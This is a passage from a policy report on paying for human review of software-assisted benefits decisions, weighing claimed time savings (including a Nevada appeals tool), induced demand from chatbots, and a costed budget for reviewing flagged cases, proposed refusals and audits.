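The most politically attractive plan is to have employees review decisions in the time that software saves, because no minister would have to ask for new money. If automation saved ten minutes on each of the 200,000 decisions, it would free the equivalent of 24 employees, enough to spend twenty minutes reviewing each of half the cases. Nevada claims a far larger saving. According to Ho and colleagues, the state agreed to a $1 million contract for its appeals tool, which reportedly cuts the time per case from several hours to five minutes.

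Such savings may not be real. If the tool's draft takes five minutes to approve only because nobody rereads the evidence, the agency has saved time by skipping the review it hoped to fund. The Roosevelt Institute cites a survey in which more than three quarters of workers said AI had added to their workload in at least one way. When Indiana replaced career caseworkers' interviews with online forms and a call centre, refusals rose by 50 per cent, and the remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes.

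New demand can also use up the time saved. Ho and colleagues imagine an agency that receives 10,000 calls a month while 15,000 people have questions. A chatbot might attract the 5,000 who never called, so the phone lines could stay busy even if the tool worked well. Those people would benefit, but the agency would have no more staff time to review decisions. An agency should therefore measure the hours saved before it counts on them, and get the finance ministry to agree in advance that it can keep them.

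### A mixed budget

An agency can combine these uses of the money, and the cheaper ones make the expensive one more effective. The agency in the example could test its reviewers before adopting the software, audit 1,000 decisions a year, and give twenty minutes to every flagged case and every proposed refusal. If a tenth of its decisions were proposed refusals and none of those were also flagged, it would have 50,000 cases to review.

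| Item | Staff | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test with 40 caseworkers | Existing staff | $60,000, once |
| Review of 30,000 flagged cases | 7 | $936,000 a year |
| Review of 20,000 proposed refusals | 5 | $624,000 a year |
| Audit of 1,000 decisions | About half a post | $70,000 a year |

The yearly cost is about $1.63 million, roughly a quarter of the cost of reviewing every decision. Recruitment, training and better access to records would add to that. The plan assigns reviewers to the decisions where a mistake does the most harm, and a refusal like Dana's would always reach someone with time to open the letter. It would still miss errors among the unflagged approvals, including cases where people receive less than they should, though the audit would estimate how many.

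The agency should request this funding per decision rather than for a fixed number of posts. If claims doubled in a recession, the same 12 reviewers would have ten minutes for each file instead of twenty. To keep the review as careful as before, the agency would need another 12 reviewers, trained before the claims arrived.
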